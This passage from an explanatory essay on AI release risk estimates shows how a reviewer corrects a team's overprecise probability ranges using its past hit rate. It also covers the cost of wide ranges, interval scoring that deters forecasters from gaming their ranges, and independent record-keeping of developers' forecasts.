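|---|---|---|---|
| The team's answer | 0.1% | 0.03–0.3% | 0.13% |
| After widening the range | 0.1% | 0.006–1.7% | 0.43% |
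| After adding the new path | 0.1% | 0.006–2.4% | 0.82% |

The mean has risen more than sixfold, although nobody has disputed the team's median. Anyone who asked only for the most typical value would have been told 0.1% throughout. The new path contributes half of the mean, but even the 90% range barely reflects it.

The result depends heavily on the team's record. If the reviewer had found that 10 of 20 past ranges held, chance alone could easily have made that number 8 or 12. The mean after widening would be about 1% with 8 and 0.25% with 12. The shape of the curve matters too. Under the conservative bound from safety cases, which requires no assumption about shape, the mean of the team's original answer could be as high as 5.3%.

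The direction of the team's misses also matters. The reviewer assumed that the misses were split equally between true values above the range and true values below it. If the true values had all been above, the ranges could have been the right width but centred too low. The reviewer would then multiply the median and both ends of the range by about 3.2, which gives a median of 0.32%, a range of 0.1% to 1% and a mean of 0.40%. The mean is almost the same as after widening, but the team's fault would have been optimism instead of overprecision.

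The reviewer must also avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the team's old ranges missed because it had overlooked failure paths, widening the current range to correct for those misses already allows for some unlisted paths, and adding the new path in full would make the estimate too high. One solution is to base the widening only on misses that had other causes.

Under the European code, the team could instead have applied a safety margin. Multiplying its median by five would give 0.5%, below the corrected mean, while multiplying by ten would give 1%, above it. The team could not have told from its original answer which margin was enough.

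### What wide ranges cost

The top of the widened range in the example is about 275 times its bottom. If a company would release the model at any risk below 0.5%, a range that wide can't settle the decision on its own, and people may ignore it. The Swiss nuclear industry had a milder version of this problem. Its first large earthquake study under the American procedure, completed in 2004, found so much uncertainty that the operators paid for a second study to reduce it.

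People can also use a wide range as an excuse. Opponents of a release can call for more research indefinitely, and supporters can say there is no reason to wait because nobody knows the risk. Asking what further work could change the decision can answer both. In the example, the new path accounts for half of the expected harm. If a month of testing could show whether that path exists, the mean would fall to 0.43% or rise to 20%, and either result would help the company decide. A month spent refining the rest of the distribution might help much less.

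Forecasters can also manipulate their ranges when they are scored on hit rate. Someone who needs a 90% hit rate can give extremely wide ranges on nine questions and one that cannot contain the answer on the tenth. The interval score removes this incentive by penalizing width as well as misses, so forecasters do best on average by giving the range they believe. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside. If the answer is 25, a range of 10 to 20 gets a penalty of 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, while a range of 5 to 30 gets only 25. If the answer is 15, the penalties are 10 and 25, so the narrower range does better.

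Scoring requires outcomes and a record kept by someone other than the developer. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in modelling AI risk depends on independent evaluation, disclosure that varies with how sensitive the information is, and institutions that can keep the risk models up to date. An outside body could collect developers' ranges before each round of tests and publish how often the results fell within them, without revealing the results that developers want to keep secret.

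Such a record might also change what managers reward. As long as managers treat a narrow range as a sign of skill, staff who report their doubts honestly will look less competent than colleagues who don't. A published hit rate would give managers another way to judge their staff.
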